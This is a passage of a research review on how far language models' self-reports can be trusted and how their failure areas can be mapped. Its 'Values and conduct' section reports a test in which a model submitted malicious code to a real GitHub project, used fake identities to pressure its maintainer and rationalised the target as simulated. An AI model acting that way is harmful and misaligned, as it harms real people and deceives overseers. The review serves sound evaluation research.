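The easiest self-reports to check are predictions of what a model would say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should say "u" when asked what the second character of its answer would be. The researchers then gave the model the original sentence in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

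They trained each model on 30,000 examples of this kind about its own behaviour, and a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. Then they tested both on new kinds of task. If the predictions relied only on the training examples, the two models should have done about equally well.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
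|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is some evidence of grounding, because the predictions changed along with the behaviour.

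The models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. Before the special training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-3.5 was less than one percentage point more accurate at predicting itself than another model was at predicting it. The models failed when the answer would have been long, such as when asked to name the main character of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by computing its answer internally, then reading off the property it was asked about, which would be much harder for a whole story than for one word.

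These results are good evidence that some models have information about themselves that other models lack. But about half of the predictions were wrong, so the results give little reason to rely on them. A user who wants to know how a model would answer a short question can ask it the question. Predictions would be most valuable for situations that nobody can safely try out, such as a long task with access to a company's accounts, and success at predicting single words is weak evidence that a model could predict its behavior in those situations.

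### Knowledge of its own grammar

A model might also predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to distinguish this resemblance from introspective access. They used 21 open models, some of which differed from each other only in the random numbers from which their training started.

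The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. They first measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

> direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers then asked the model in a prompt which sentence was better. If a model had access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

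The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. A model's replies and probabilities also agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. A learner of English could therefore believe what such a model says about a sentence, while a linguist who wanted to know how the model itself treats the sentence should look at the probabilities.

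Binder's comparison used no near twins, so part of each model's advantage may have come from being unlike the model it was compared with. But Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves and Song's had not, so another possible explanation is that models need training before they can use the information they have. Researchers could test this by training a near twin on a model's behaviour and checking whether it predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself.

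### Preferences learned in training

Knowing what a model will choose is less useful than knowing why. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples contained no such description. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out that the training might have taught the models to call themselves risk-seeking while teaching them to take risks, so their study tested more detailed self-reports.

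They devised the test of invented characters and hidden weights that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted. Here 100 characters chose between things such as flats, each with five features weighted at random from −100 to +100. A character always picked the option with the higher score:

> score = sum of (weight of each feature × value of that feature)

Training showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 50 choices by each character, but not the weights behind those choices. The researchers inferred the weights the models were using from new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, which shows that common sense about flats was not enough to state the weights accurately.

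After the models practiced stating the weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The practice also made the models better at describing preferences that the researchers had not given them.

At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights (0.54²), and at 0.75 they account for about 56%. A buyer can learn from such reports roughly which features drove a recommendation, but a bank that needed to show how much an applicant's age had counted would have to test the model's decisions directly.

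The reports' accuracy also doesn't show that they came from the process they described. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models for evidence that they did. They built 32 pairs of models, training each pair on one character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. They then measured how much each internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on the same layer, or stage of processing, while in the inaccurate ones, choosing relied most on a later layer than reporting did.

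A check of this kind doesn't require anyone to know the right report, so it could help most with reports that nobody can verify. So far it has worked only for numerical preferences that researchers had taught the models. Some smaller models in the same study chose very well, but the weights they reported tended to run in the opposite direction to those they used.

### States that researchers plant

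Researchers can know the right answer to a question about a model's internal state if they put the state there themselves. Lindsey did this with Claude models, using a method called concept injection. A pattern that represents bread, for example, is the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" minus its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added such a pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

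With the pattern added at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Suppose that researchers run 200 trials and plant a concept in half of them. At these rates, the model would say:

| | Concept planted | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", and names it | 20 | 0 |
| "No" | 80 | 100 |

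Every "yes" would be right, but only 100 of the 180 "no" answers (about 56%) would be. Even a "yes" is not quite certain, because a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The injections probably didn't just make the model more agreeable, because they didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Trials also counted as successes only if the model reported a thought before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own text. The experiment couldn't confirm vivid details, such as Opus 4.1's description of one injected thought as overly intense.

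A model may even answer "no" when it has information that a concept was planted. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed them before asking whether a concept had been planted. The probability of "yes" barely moved, from 0.2% without a concept to 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without a concept and 39.9% with one. Even without that document, a signal for "yes" appeared in the later layers, but it faded in the last few and had little effect on the answer.

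The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Planted concepts also made the Qwen model more likely to answer "yes" to confusing questions such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't), so some of the effect may be a general loss of certainty. A user who asks one model once, in one wording, therefore learns very little from a denial.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

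In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials with intelligible replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

The model's repeated wrong guess of "apple" suggests that it detects something unusual and then fills in a common, concrete word. If it could partly read the planted concept, its mistakes should resemble that concept, so that "justice" might come out as "law". In a further experiment, the researchers made the concept word appear in the model's earlier reply. This helped the model name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection, which also suggests that the two abilities are separate. On this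 account, the model names the concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept, whether or not it has recognised anything.

Qwen also gave some false "yes" answers. With an injection at one of the layers where the effect seemed most genuine, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still reported injected thoughts more often than that, so general confusion doesn't explain the whole result.

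*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes components that produce a default answer of "no" and others that suppress those components when a concept has been planted. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar circuit that makes it decline to answer unless a name is familiar. In both cases, a simple switch can produce a report that looks fairly sophisticated.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested whether three small models could identify which of ten positions had been altered, with "none" as another option, while the text stayed the same. Guessing a position would give 10% accuracy on the altered trials.

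| Model | Right position when altered | "None" when unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

One small group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two others affected which position it gave. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different position, the models' answers tended to change to match, which is strong evidence of grounding. But LLaMA reported a change in more than a third of the trials that had none, so Claude's lack of false alarms doesn't generalize to every model or every way of asking.

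Singh and colleagues object that such reports may track irregularity in general, including oddities in the text, rather than the model's internal states. The position study replies that detecting a change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through a route inside the model and doesn't merely turn the change straight into words. It also found that models could not locate random disturbances of the same size, so they were not simply detecting the size of the change. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models represent their own states. Lindsey, too, offers only indirect evidence of that.

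Planted concepts are also unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the components that detect planted signals and those that report naturally arising ones. Some models route each word through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained such models to report which expert ranked highest for a particular word, which involves no planting. A log of the computation records the true answer, and in one model a random guess would be right one time in 256. Models could learn to make such reports without losing other abilities. Training against such a log is a much better reason to believe a report than fluent talk about inner processing, but few users need to know which expert handled a word.

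### Moods

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own wellbeing, and researchers have given them questionnaires about emotion. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings describe the state a model was in before the question. They recorded 100 conversations with each of eight open models. For each model they trained four probes, which measured from its activations how closely its state resembled happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. At each turn, they also asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9.

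Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading just after the question. Over a conversation, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probes' readings fell.

Asking the question had changed the model's state. It typically moved the probe readings by 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that had continued normally. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea and then measures the cooler temperature.

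When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards happiness, for example, its happiness rating usually went up, so the ratings depended at least partly on the model's internal state. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. A model's happiness rating might depend more on what the interest probe measured than on what the happiness probe measured.

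The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading chatbots, and results did not improve with size within that range. The probes could also be wrong about what they measure, though they passed two tests that didn't involve ratings. In one, they gave higher happiness readings to replies that the models wrote when told to sound happy. A probe that detects a happy style would pass that test too, so the study is better evidence against numerical ratings than evidence that the models have moods. For tracking such a state over time, using a probe would be better than asking the model.

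### Reasons for an answer

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, that it carried the one, describes a sound method that it did not use. A pupil can still learn addition from the explanation because each step is easy to check, but a researcher who wants to know how Claude adds would have to trace the computation.

The same distinction applies to subjects where errors matter more. Suppose a model advises a doctor against a drug and says it harms the kidneys. The doctor can look up whether it does, and if so, that is a good reason to avoid the drug, but it may not be why the model gave the advice. If the real cause was a brand name in the question, the model may recommend a similar drug for the next patient, with an equally good explanation.

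Reports about intention can also be systematically wrong. Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with the out-of-place word "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey retroactively planted the concept of bread in its activations before the word, the model said it had meant to say the word. This second report was grounded, since it depended on an earlier internal state, but it was false. Claude had never chosen the word, and the planted concept was misleading evidence that it had.

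Plunkett's experiments show that models can sometimes report the factors behind a choice, but those factors were simple weights, and the researchers had many choices to compare with the reports. Someone who gets one explanation of one answer usually has no such set of choices to check it against. Users should therefore judge the explanation as an argument for the answer, not as a record of where the answer came from.

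### Values and conduct

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, gives companies a reason not to rely on what a model says it considers harmful when they decide whether to let it act on their behalf. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After failing at first, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack didn't succeed.

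The UK's AI safety institute published its investigation in October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to that point, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful, but attacked anyway when allowed to continue. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

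In a separate analysis by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally available models were switched off.

Strictly, the model's answer was about the world, not about itself. "This attack would be harmful" can be true whatever the speaker does next, and people also do things they know are harmful. The finding would cast more doubt on self-reports if the researchers had asked Mythos 5 whether it would carry out the attack and it had said no. The finding does show that we can't infer what a model will do from the moral judgements it gives when asked, though many people would be tempted to.

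The reasons the model gave in its written reasoning were no better a guide. It often justified continuing by concluding that the target was simulated, even when it had evidence that the target was real. The institute found that the model never made the opposite mistake of taking a simulated target for a real one. Honest confusion should sometimes have produced that mistake too, so the reasoning probably followed from what the model was already doing.

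The other three models' lower attack rates suggest that this is not a fixed feature of all models. Anthropic had to replay the situation many times to find that out. A company that wants to know whether a model will respect a limit needs similar trials, including some in which breaking the limit is the easiest way to finish the job.

### Reports of experience

Researchers can't check a model's reports of pain, pleasure or any other conscious experience against its choices or against a state they planted in it. A probe may find an internal pattern that accompanies talk of sadness, but it can't show that the model feels anything. Whether these reports could count as introspection is therefore largely a philosophical question.

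Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, gives three arguments that a language model's reports about itself can't be believed. The first is that introspection requires a subject that persists while it examines itself, and a language model has none. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova notes that each step of a conversation is a separate computation and that different steps may run in different data centres. On this view, the character who seems to be speaking is like the narrator of a fictional diary, which can be full of self-examination even though the narrator doesn't exist.

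One possible reply is that a momentary report needs a subject only for that moment. Someone whose memory loss is so severe that they can't connect one minute with the next can still tell a doctor that their head hurts. Zakharova could answer that the patient is still one living person throughout. The argument then depends on what makes something a subject, and showing that a model's computations are scattered doesn't settle that.

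Zakharova's second argument is that nobody can introspect a state and be wrong about whose state it is. If you feel a headache, you can't wonder whether it belongs to your neighbour. Gemini's estimate of its temperature isn't protected from this error, because Gemini based it on text that would have supported the same estimate about any other system. This is a strong objection to counting the estimate as introspection, but it is weaker against reports of planted concepts, because the text is the same with and without the concept and so can't be the basis of the report.

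But one of Lederman and Mahowald's controls strengthens the objection. They injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so any signal it had there did not identify which model had been changed. At some other layers it answered "yes" more often about itself, which is limited evidence of a signal specifically about its own state.

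The third argument is about how to define introspection. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish count a process as introspection if a system uses it to represent its own current mental states and can use the information to guide its behaviour. Zakharova objects that many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. A laptop that slows down when it overheats is an example. Kammerer and Frankish can exclude the laptop because its temperature isn't a mental state, but they then need to say which of a language model's states are mental, which is as hard to settle as the original question.

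Even if all three arguments fail, a model that introspects need not be conscious. Comșa and Shanahan presume that Gemini's temperature report involved no experience, and Lindsey does not claim that Claude's reports did. Fluent descriptions of feelings are also poor evidence of experience, because models learn from text in which people describe their feelings and would produce such descriptions whether or not they had any. Philosophers call this the gaming problem. Denials are no more informative, because developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings, and it would go on saying so even if it had them.

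Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that developers train models to answer checkable questions about themselves, hoping that the resulting honesty and skill would extend to questions about experience. The results so far are mixed. Plunkett's models, after training to report preferences they had been taught, got better at reporting other preferences too, but Binder's training did not consistently help on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task. Geiping adds that the training questions would differ in kind from questions about experience, because the training questions have answers that exist independently of the report. A model could become excellent at naming the expert subnetwork that handled each word and still describe feelings only as people do.

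### The reports compared

The best-supported reports are those that researchers have compared with many known answers, in the same model and with the same kind of question.

| What the report is about | What researchers check it against | Result | Standing as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is | Developers' records | Can be right through training alone, but some models deny settings they have | Good for facts that developers have taught it and kept up to date |
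| Its own short answers | The answers it gives when asked | About 49% right after training, compared with 32% to 37% for another model | Weak, and asking the question is better |
| Its own knowledge of grammar | Probabilities it gives to sentences | No advantage over a near twin in 21 models | Poor as a guide to the model, better as a guide to grammar |
| Preferences learned in training | Its choices | Correlation of about 0.5, or 0.75 after practice | Fair for the kind of choice tested |
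| A planted concept | The researchers' record | About 20% detected and named by the best model, with no false alarms in 100 trials | Strong for "yes" in that test, weak for "no", doubtful for details |
| Moods | Probes of its activations | 2% of variation explained before the question, 14% after | Weak, because asking changes the state |
| Reasons for an answer | Traces of the computation | Claude described a method of addition it had not used | Poor as a record of the cause, though the argument may be sound |
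| Right and wrong | Its conduct in replays | Often called an attack harmful and carried it out | Poor as a prediction of conduct |
| Experience | Nothing independent | None | Little or none, whether the model claims experience or denies it |

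## How can the areas where a model fails be mapped?

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to which of its answers are wrong, and its reports about itself are often worse. To find where a model fails, we therefore have to test it from outside and look for failure areas. These are groups of inputs that we can describe and on which the model errs much more often than it does on average. A user with a map of these areas could decide from the question whether to check the answer before relying on it.

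### Why users meet the gaps more often than they expect

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a simple piece of mathematics to show why an average can hide so much. Imagine every possible question as a point on a line, with similar questions close together. Each question has a number as its right answer, and that number drifts at random as we move along the line, so neighbouring questions have similar answers and distant ones may not. The language model knows the right answer at scattered points. For any other question, it draws a straight line between the two nearest known answers and reads off an estimate. If the nearest known points are a and b, the expected error on question x is:

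> error at x = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. In a gap 8 units long, it is about 0.9 one unit from either end and 2 in the middle. In a gap 2 units long, it never exceeds 0.5. To find the average over a gap of length X, let d be the distance from one end. The average of d is X/2 and the average of d² is X²/3, so:

> mean error in the gap = mean of d(X − d)/X = X/2 − X/3 = X/6

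Longer gaps therefore have larger errors, and they also take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen question is more likely to fall in one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. An engineer who lists the spans gets an average length of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones:

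> 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Its size depends on how uneven the gaps are, so with equal spans the engineer and the walker would agree. Gans assumes that known points fall at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, which makes the gaps very uneven. The average gap is then 1/λ long, but the gap that a question falls in is 2/λ long on average. The mean error is 1/(6λ) if we count every gap once, and twice that, 1/(3λ), if we count every question once.

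Suppose the walker can safely cross spans of up to 6 metres on average. The bridge looks safe by the engineer's average of 5, but the average the walker experiences is 6.8, which is a good reason to stay off it. Someone who can see the spans would do better to use the short ones and go round the long ones. In Gans's model, a user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the whole tool, and may sensibly reject one that would be valuable on many questions. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones would still make up 80% of the distance. Similarly, a larger language model's errors may be smaller everywhere but no more evenly spread.

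The doubling is less alarming than it seems, because a test that draws its questions at random from those users ask counts each question once and needs no correction. The average misleads when testers give each region equal weight, or when they take most of their questions from subjects that the training text covers well. But even a correct average doesn't show where the gaps are, however testers choose their questions.

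Gans's model is also deliberately unrealistic. Real questions vary in many ways at once, and training text covers some subjects more densely than others. "Error" here means the expected squared distance between a numerical answer and the right one, so the formulas don't give the share of answers that are wrong. People also ask about famous things more than obscure ones, so their questions may avoid the gaps. Some subjects, such as addition, have no gaps of this kind, because a language model that has learned the rule doesn't need to have seen neighbouring sums.

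### Sorting questions by subject

The simplest way to map where a model fails is to choose the areas in advance. Testers label each question by subject, mark the model's answers, and report the accuracy for each subject. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research problems about materials, reports scores this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% overall (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 58.4%) and between 32.2% and 65.2% in individual domains. The overall interval is almost ten points wide, and the interval for a single domain will usually be wider because each domain has fewer questions.

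Choosing areas in advance prevents testers from drawing the boundaries around errors they have already seen. But familiar labels often cover questions that differ greatly in difficulty. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, within one mathematics test, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. Cacioli's subject groups also combined questions of very different difficulty.

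A subject average also gives the same forecast for every question in the subject. It can't rank the questions by risk, so within a subject its AUROC is only 0.5.

### Rating what a question demands

We could instead describe questions by what makes them hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as the length of a task. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

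A language model rates each question on the scales, and the researchers check a sample of its ratings against people's. They then give the questions to the model under test. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, and we can also say why, because the question demands much more of the second ability than the model has.

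To make more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and compared it with two programs that worked directly from the wording of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

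| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Wording, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Wording, turned into lists of numbers | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted results no better than a trained model that read the question. They did better than that model when the questions changed, which is also when a user most needs a map. But their predictions still got worse, especially for models that reason step by step. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because their questions didn't cover every combination of demands, and because few were hard enough for the best models to fail. The second problem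 has probably grown, because today's leading models would fail fewer of these questions than the 15 models tested, which are all now old.

*Nature* published the study in 2026. Microsoft reports that the study's predictions of success on new tasks were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. If this means that 88% of the predictions were right, the baseline for comparison is the 71% accuracy of always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed on these questions. But the figure may not be the share of correct predictions, because it is very close to GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks.

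### Estimating difficulty from other models' answers

Examiners have a way to measure difficulty without describing it. Item response theory estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is from a single table of marked answers. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version:

> probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

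A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Given a table of which models answered which questions correctly, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable.

This version gives each model a single ability score, and a model with a higher score is more likely to answer every question correctly. It therefore can't represent a model that does better than another in physics but worse in case law. To map a model's weak subjects, researchers use versions in which each model has several abilities and each question draws on them to different degrees.

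The estimates also need many test-takers. Examiners may have thousands of students, but there are far fewer language models to test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise. A new question has no estimated difficulty until someone has tested a range of models on it, and the user could have looked up the answer in that time.

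To get round this, Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, estimated a question's characteristics from its text. They used 11 sets of questions, trained their program on 80% of a set, and used it to predict the results on the rest of that set and on the others. They measured how well it predicted which models would get a given question right, and which questions a given model would get right. Only the second kind of prediction helps to map where a model fails. The program did well at both within a set, but on other sets it ranked questions for a given model at close to chance.

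Even that result overstates typical performance, because Shang and colleagues reported the 90th percentile of the AUROCs, which only a tenth of the models exceeded. They warn that such predictions shouldn't replace direct tests. *Beyond Scores* (2026) had more success with 41 models, sometimes predicting results on one benchmark from answers to another. But that study used mathematics questions, which are more alike than questions about trivia and law. It also compared its forecasts mainly with methods that score 0.5 because they treat every new question alike.

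### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery looks for what a model's wrong answers have in common. A "slice" is a group of examples with a high error rate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes how an earlier method, Domino, does this for programs that classify pictures. Domino converts each picture into a list of numbers, groups similar pictures on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, and then finds a phrase that fits the group. The phrase comes from a separate model with no access to how the classifier works, so it may not identify the cause of the errors. For example, it might describe a slice as "dogs in snow" when the classifier is failing on bright backgrounds, and a user who avoided only snow would still get errors.

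EvalTree applies a related idea to language models, though it groups the questions before looking at the errors. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question tests, and other software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. The program then splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions and keeps splitting the groups until it reaches single questions. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it. A branch of the resulting tree might run from mathematics through algebra to a particular kind of equation.

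The program then works down the tree, testing whether the accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model gets 20 of the 50 questions in a group right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time, so the group is probably weak. If the model got 4 of 10 right, its accuracy would still be 40%, but a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly 17% of the time, so the evidence would be poor. A group counts as a weakness only if its larger subgroups also fail the test. This stops the program from reporting "algebra" when the model has trouble only with abstract algebra.

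Zeng and colleagues checked the trees on questions that they hadn't used to find the weak groups. Accuracy on new questions from those groups was generally below the threshold, even when they built the tree from one mathematics benchmark and took the new questions from another. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were real, but it doesn't show how well the tree would predict individual errors. Both benchmarks contained mathematics, so the result also gives little evidence of how well a tree built from one subject would work on another.

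A group where a model scores poorly can also reveal a fault in the marking. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Someone who read only the group's name would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4.

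Other programs write or choose new questions as they go. The method in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) looks for passages similar to ones the model has already got wrong, and tests the model on them next. With a limited number of questions, it found 26.7% more errors than one alternative program and about 40 times as many as another. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its search between finding new kinds of failure and collecting more examples of known ones, to separate recurring weaknesses from isolated mistakes.

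Such searches find weak areas efficiently, but they can't measure how weak those areas are. If a program finds 200 errors in 400 questions about minor treaties, the model's error rate on minor treaties isn't necessarily 50%, because the program kept moving towards questions the model gets wrong. Measuring the rate requires a fresh random sample of questions from the area.

### Training one model to predict another's errors

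A user may care more about whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong than about the name of the area it belongs to. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on graded answers from eight models. The trained model reads a question, an answer and the name of the model that gave the answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right.

On new questions from the same test, the predictor's AUROC was 0.890 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for answers from Gemma 3 27B. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, it was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for that model's own estimates of the probability that its answers were true. The predictor also reached AUROCs of about 0.88 on two models left out of its training.

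A new set of questions affected calibration more than discrimination. On trivia questions, the AUROC was still 0.896, but the predicted probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities using marked answers to 5% of the trivia questions, the average error fell to about three points. A firm could make the same adjustment by marking a modest sample of answers to its own questions.

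These AUROCs are higher than those for the demand ratings, but the comparison isn't fair, because this predictor is given the answer and can sometimes detect that it is false. It is least likely to help on subjects about which both models lack information. It also works only after the model has answered, whereas a user could decide not to ask a question because of its demand ratings. Its output is a list of probabilities, so someone would still have to group the answers and describe the groups to get a map of areas that a person could remember.

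*PredictaBoard* (2025) scores each language model together with a predictor of its errors. This makes sense because users may do better with a model that fails more often if they can foresee where it fails.

### Rewording and repeating

All the methods so far need somebody to mark the answers. Asking a question again can reveal errors without an answer key, because a model that gives two incompatible answers must be wrong at least once.

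Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed only a little, but on many questions models switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates of more than 23% in the worst cases. Such changes can cancel out in the average, as when rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Models often got at least one version right, which suggests that they had the information but didn't always retrieve it.

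*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt had smaller and mostly non-significant effects when models could answer freely instead of with a single token. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) put each question in six wordings and found that some of the models that answered most consistently across them were among the less accurate.

Repeating a question in the same words has a similar limitation, because it does not reliably reveal errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 15 more times and separated errors that varied between attempts from errors that recurred every time. They then tested a method that measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It distinguished varying errors from right answers well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92.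 For repeated errors, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, which is near chance (0.5) or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones.

Reasoning step by step seems to make a model's errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. The chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, rising from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one mathematics test. Reasoning also made the models right much more often, but the errors that remained were harder to find by asking again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found an extreme case on the American law school admission test, where leading models repeated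 their few errors in all five attempts.

Disagreement between attempts is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is only a weak reason to skip the check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test, though it never exceeded 0.6.

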